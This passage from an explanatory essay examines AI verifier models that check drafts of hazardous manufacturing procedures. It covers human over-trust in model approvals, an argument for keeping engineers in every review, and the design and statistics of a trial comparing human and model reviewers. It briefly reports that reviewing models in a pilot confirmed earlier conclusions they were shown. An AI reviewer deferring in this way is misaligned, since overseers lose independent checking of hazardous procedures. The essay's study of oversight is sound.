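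### When a person reads a draft that a model has approved

In most pipelines for hazardous work, a person would read the draft after the verifier model, knowing that it had already passed a check. If knowing this makes them read less carefully, the pipeline loses part of the protection they were meant to add. The FDA warned Purolea about a form of this over-reliance.

Suppose a set of procedures contains 100 errors. The model finds 60, and the generator repairs all 60 correctly. A person reviewing the original procedures alone would find 70, leaving 30. The table shows how many errors remain if the person reads the drafts after the model has approved them.

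| How the person reads the approved drafts | Finds, of the 40 errors left by the model | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| As carefully as when alone, and the 40 are no harder than average | 28 | 12 |
| As carefully as when alone, but the 40 are harder than average | 16 | 24 |
| Quickly, trusting the approval | 8 | 32 |
| Signs without reading | 0 | 40 |

In the third row, adding a useful model has made the result slightly worse than having a person alone. More generally, if the model misses a share *m* of the errors, the person misses a share *q* of those that remain, and a person alone would miss a share *h*, the combination leaves fewer errors only when

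*m* × *q* < *h*.

Here *m* is 0.4 and *h* is 0.3, so the person has to find more than a quarter of the errors the model missed.

The second and third rows would be easy to confuse. In both, the reviewer finds fewer errors than usual, but in the second this is because the remaining errors are hard to find, and in the third because the reviewer has stopped looking. An experiment could separate the two by giving all reviewers the same drafts, with the same errors, and telling a random half that a model had approved the text. Any difference between the groups would be due to being told of the approval. Neither OpenAI's tests nor VerifiedLab included such a comparison.

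Human experts may check a procedure less carefully once a verifier has approved it. In Song's pilot, reviewing models that saw earlier conclusions confirmed them. That result may not carry over to people, but a reviewer under time pressure has an obvious motive to do the same. A good verifier also makes errors rarer in the drafts that the person reads. If one procedure in ten is faulty and the verifier performs as BioPRM did on whole protocols, about one in 41 approved procedures is faulty. A reviewer could read approved drafts for weeks without finding an error, which would make it hard to stay alert.

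Several changes to the pipeline might help, though each would need testing. Reviewers could record their own findings before seeing the model's verdict. This prevents the approval from influencing their first reading, but gives up most of the time saved. Instead of a single "approved", the verifier could list which checks it ran and which it could not run, so the reviewer knows that nobody has compared the draft with the residue limits. A factory could also keep reviewers looking for errors, and measure how many they miss, by planting an occasional error in approved drafts and removing it before release.

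### Should a model's review ever replace a person's?

In *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, an opinion article on plant design, Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026) argue for keeping a person in every review. They describe a system in which AI agents propose changes to a plant's design, ordinary engineering software checks them, and engineers authorise them. They write that reviewing agents may help with qualities that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a piping layout is easy to maintain, but that the agents' output is "evidence for a human reviewer, not verification in itself".

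Schweidtmann and Demeyer argue that reviewing agents are slower and less predictable than rule checks, and that an agent built on the same model as the designer is not truly independent. They add that engineers contribute judgement and can be held accountable. They also argue that mistakes are harder to reverse than in software, since someone may already have built the wrongly specified vessel.

The first two reasons are good arguments for using rule checks and a different model where possible. They are weaker arguments for using a person, who is slower than the model, is also unpredictable, and may have trained alongside the other reviewer. Accountability, by contrast, doesn't depend on who finds more errors, so a company can require a named engineer to answer for a procedure even if a model is better at checking it. In US drug manufacturing, two people have to sign the master production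 record.

However, that engineer can be accountable without repeating every check, and this could save a lot of time. In the earlier example of 1,000 procedures with 120 errors, BioPRM missed 36 errors, and checking its flags took 46 hours. If a person needs 30 minutes to read a procedure in full and misses 30 per cent of errors, reading all 1,000 would take 500 hours, more than ten times as long, and would also miss 36 errors.

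I wouldn't put much weight on this calculation for a real factory. BioPRM was trained on errors made in the same way as those in its test, and the person's miss rate is invented. Even if the person and the model miss the same number of errors, the harm can differ, for instance if the person misses small slips in quantities and the model misses an error involving the swab test. The time saved also comes entirely from not reading unflagged text, so nobody would catch what the model missed.

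Schweidtmann and Demeyer would let agents replace existing checks where evidence shows that the agents do at least as well, within limits that regulators and operators accept. They also warn that junior engineers, who learn their craft partly through routine checking, could lose some of that training, which error counts would not capture. Their article reports no experiment, and Demeyer has a commercial interest in how this work is organised because he founded a company that develops software for AI-assisted plant engineering.

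The easiest first use to justify would be comparing a draft with a trusted document, which is close to what VerifiedLab's verifiers did well. A model could take over checking that each concentration, volume and temperature matches the factory's standard. The engineer would still search for missing requirements and could spend more time doing so. A factory could test whether this arrangement reduces serious errors.

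### A fair trial

A trial would have four arms: one person, one model, one person with the model's review, and two people. Each arm would check the same procedures, written by the generator the factory uses. No person should see the same draft twice, so the organisers would rotate drafts among reviewers of similar experience.

| Comparison | What it would tell the factory |
|---|---|
| Person with model, against one person | Whether the model is worth adding |
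| Person with model, against the model alone | Whether the person still finds anything important |
| Person with model, against two people | Whether the model can take the second reviewer's place |
| Model alone, against one person | Which is better when there is time for only one check |

The drafts should contain both natural and planted errors. A separate panel of experts, with plenty of time and the factory's full documents, could search the drafts for natural errors. If an arm of the trial flagged something new, the panel would decide whether it was a real error without knowing which arm had flagged it. The trial needs planted errors because the count of natural errors would still leave out any that everybody missed.

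Some drafts in the trial should have no known errors. Reviewers who know that every draft is faulty will keep reading until they find something, which they wouldn't do on an ordinary working day. Ideally, the share of faulty drafts would be close to what the factory normally sees, but that would require a much larger trial, so the organisers will probably have to compromise.

The panel should grade the severity of each error before seeing any results. The main outcome would be the number of severe errors that each arm misses. The trial would also count false alarms and record the time spent, including time spent investigating them. To measure the effect on the released text, the organisers would also have to count the errors that remain after the generator revises the draft.

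The result could depend on details of the two mixed arms, such as whether the second person works separately from the first, and whether a person reads the draft before or after the model's comments. The trial should use the order the factory plans to use, or test both orders. It should also fix the model's version, instructions and threshold in advance, because adjusting them after seeing the errors will make the model look better than it is.

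Neither OpenAI's tests nor VerifiedLab comes close to this design, and neither tested a person working with a model.

### How many errors the trial needs

Suppose a reviewer misses a share *p* of errors of a certain kind. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all *n* planted errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is roughly 3/*n*. If the reviewer finds all 300 of 300 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be about 1 per cent. A single miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

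If the generator makes 12 severe errors in every 100 procedures, a verifier that misses 1 per cent of them would let through about one severe error in every 830 procedures. Some factories might accept that for a cleaning procedure, but others wouldn't accept it for a procedure that controls a toxic gas.

The limit applies only to errors like the planted ones. Testing a reviewer on 300 wrong concentrations doesn't show how often the reviewer overlooks a missing rinse. If the 300 errors are split equally among five kinds, even a perfect score on the 60 errors of each kind leaves an upper limit of about 5 per cent on the miss rate for that kind. Lowering every limit to 1 per cent would take 1,500 planted errors. Because 300 copies of the same slip are closer to one test than to 300, the errors also need to vary within each kind.

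The recall of current verifiers suggests that a perfect score is unlikely, so comparing the two arms will probably be more informative. Suppose two people miss 15 per cent of severe errors and a person with a model misses 10 per cent. If the two arms' misses were unrelated, the trial would need about 690 severe errors to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the misses had a correlation of 0.5, about 350 would be enough. Although correlated misses are a problem in a pipeline, they help in this trial because errors that both arms miss add no noise to the comparison.

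Before testing whether a model can replace a reviewer, the factory has to decide how much worse a result it would tolerate. Finding no significant difference wouldn't show that the model is as good, since the trial may just have been too small. If the old and new arrangements both really miss 10 per cent of severe errors, again with a correlation of 0.5, a trial with about 280 severe errors would usually be enough to rule out that the new one misses at least five percentage points more. Ruling out a difference of two percentage points would take about 1,770.

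Relying on natural errors alone would be impractical, because at 12 severe errors per 100 procedures, finding 350 would take about 2,900 procedures. Planting one error in each of half the drafts would reduce the number needed to 700. The three arms that involve people need four readings of each draft, so at 30 minutes per reading the reviewers would spend about 1,400 hours, not counting the panel's work. A single factory might find that too expensive, but several companies with similar equipment could share the cost.

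The results would also soon be out of date, and a newer model isn't necessarily a better verifier. A factory could keep some of the planted errors secret and use them to retest whenever the model changes. Testing the model alone would be easy to repeat, but it wouldn't show whether the people working with the new model had begun to trust it too much.
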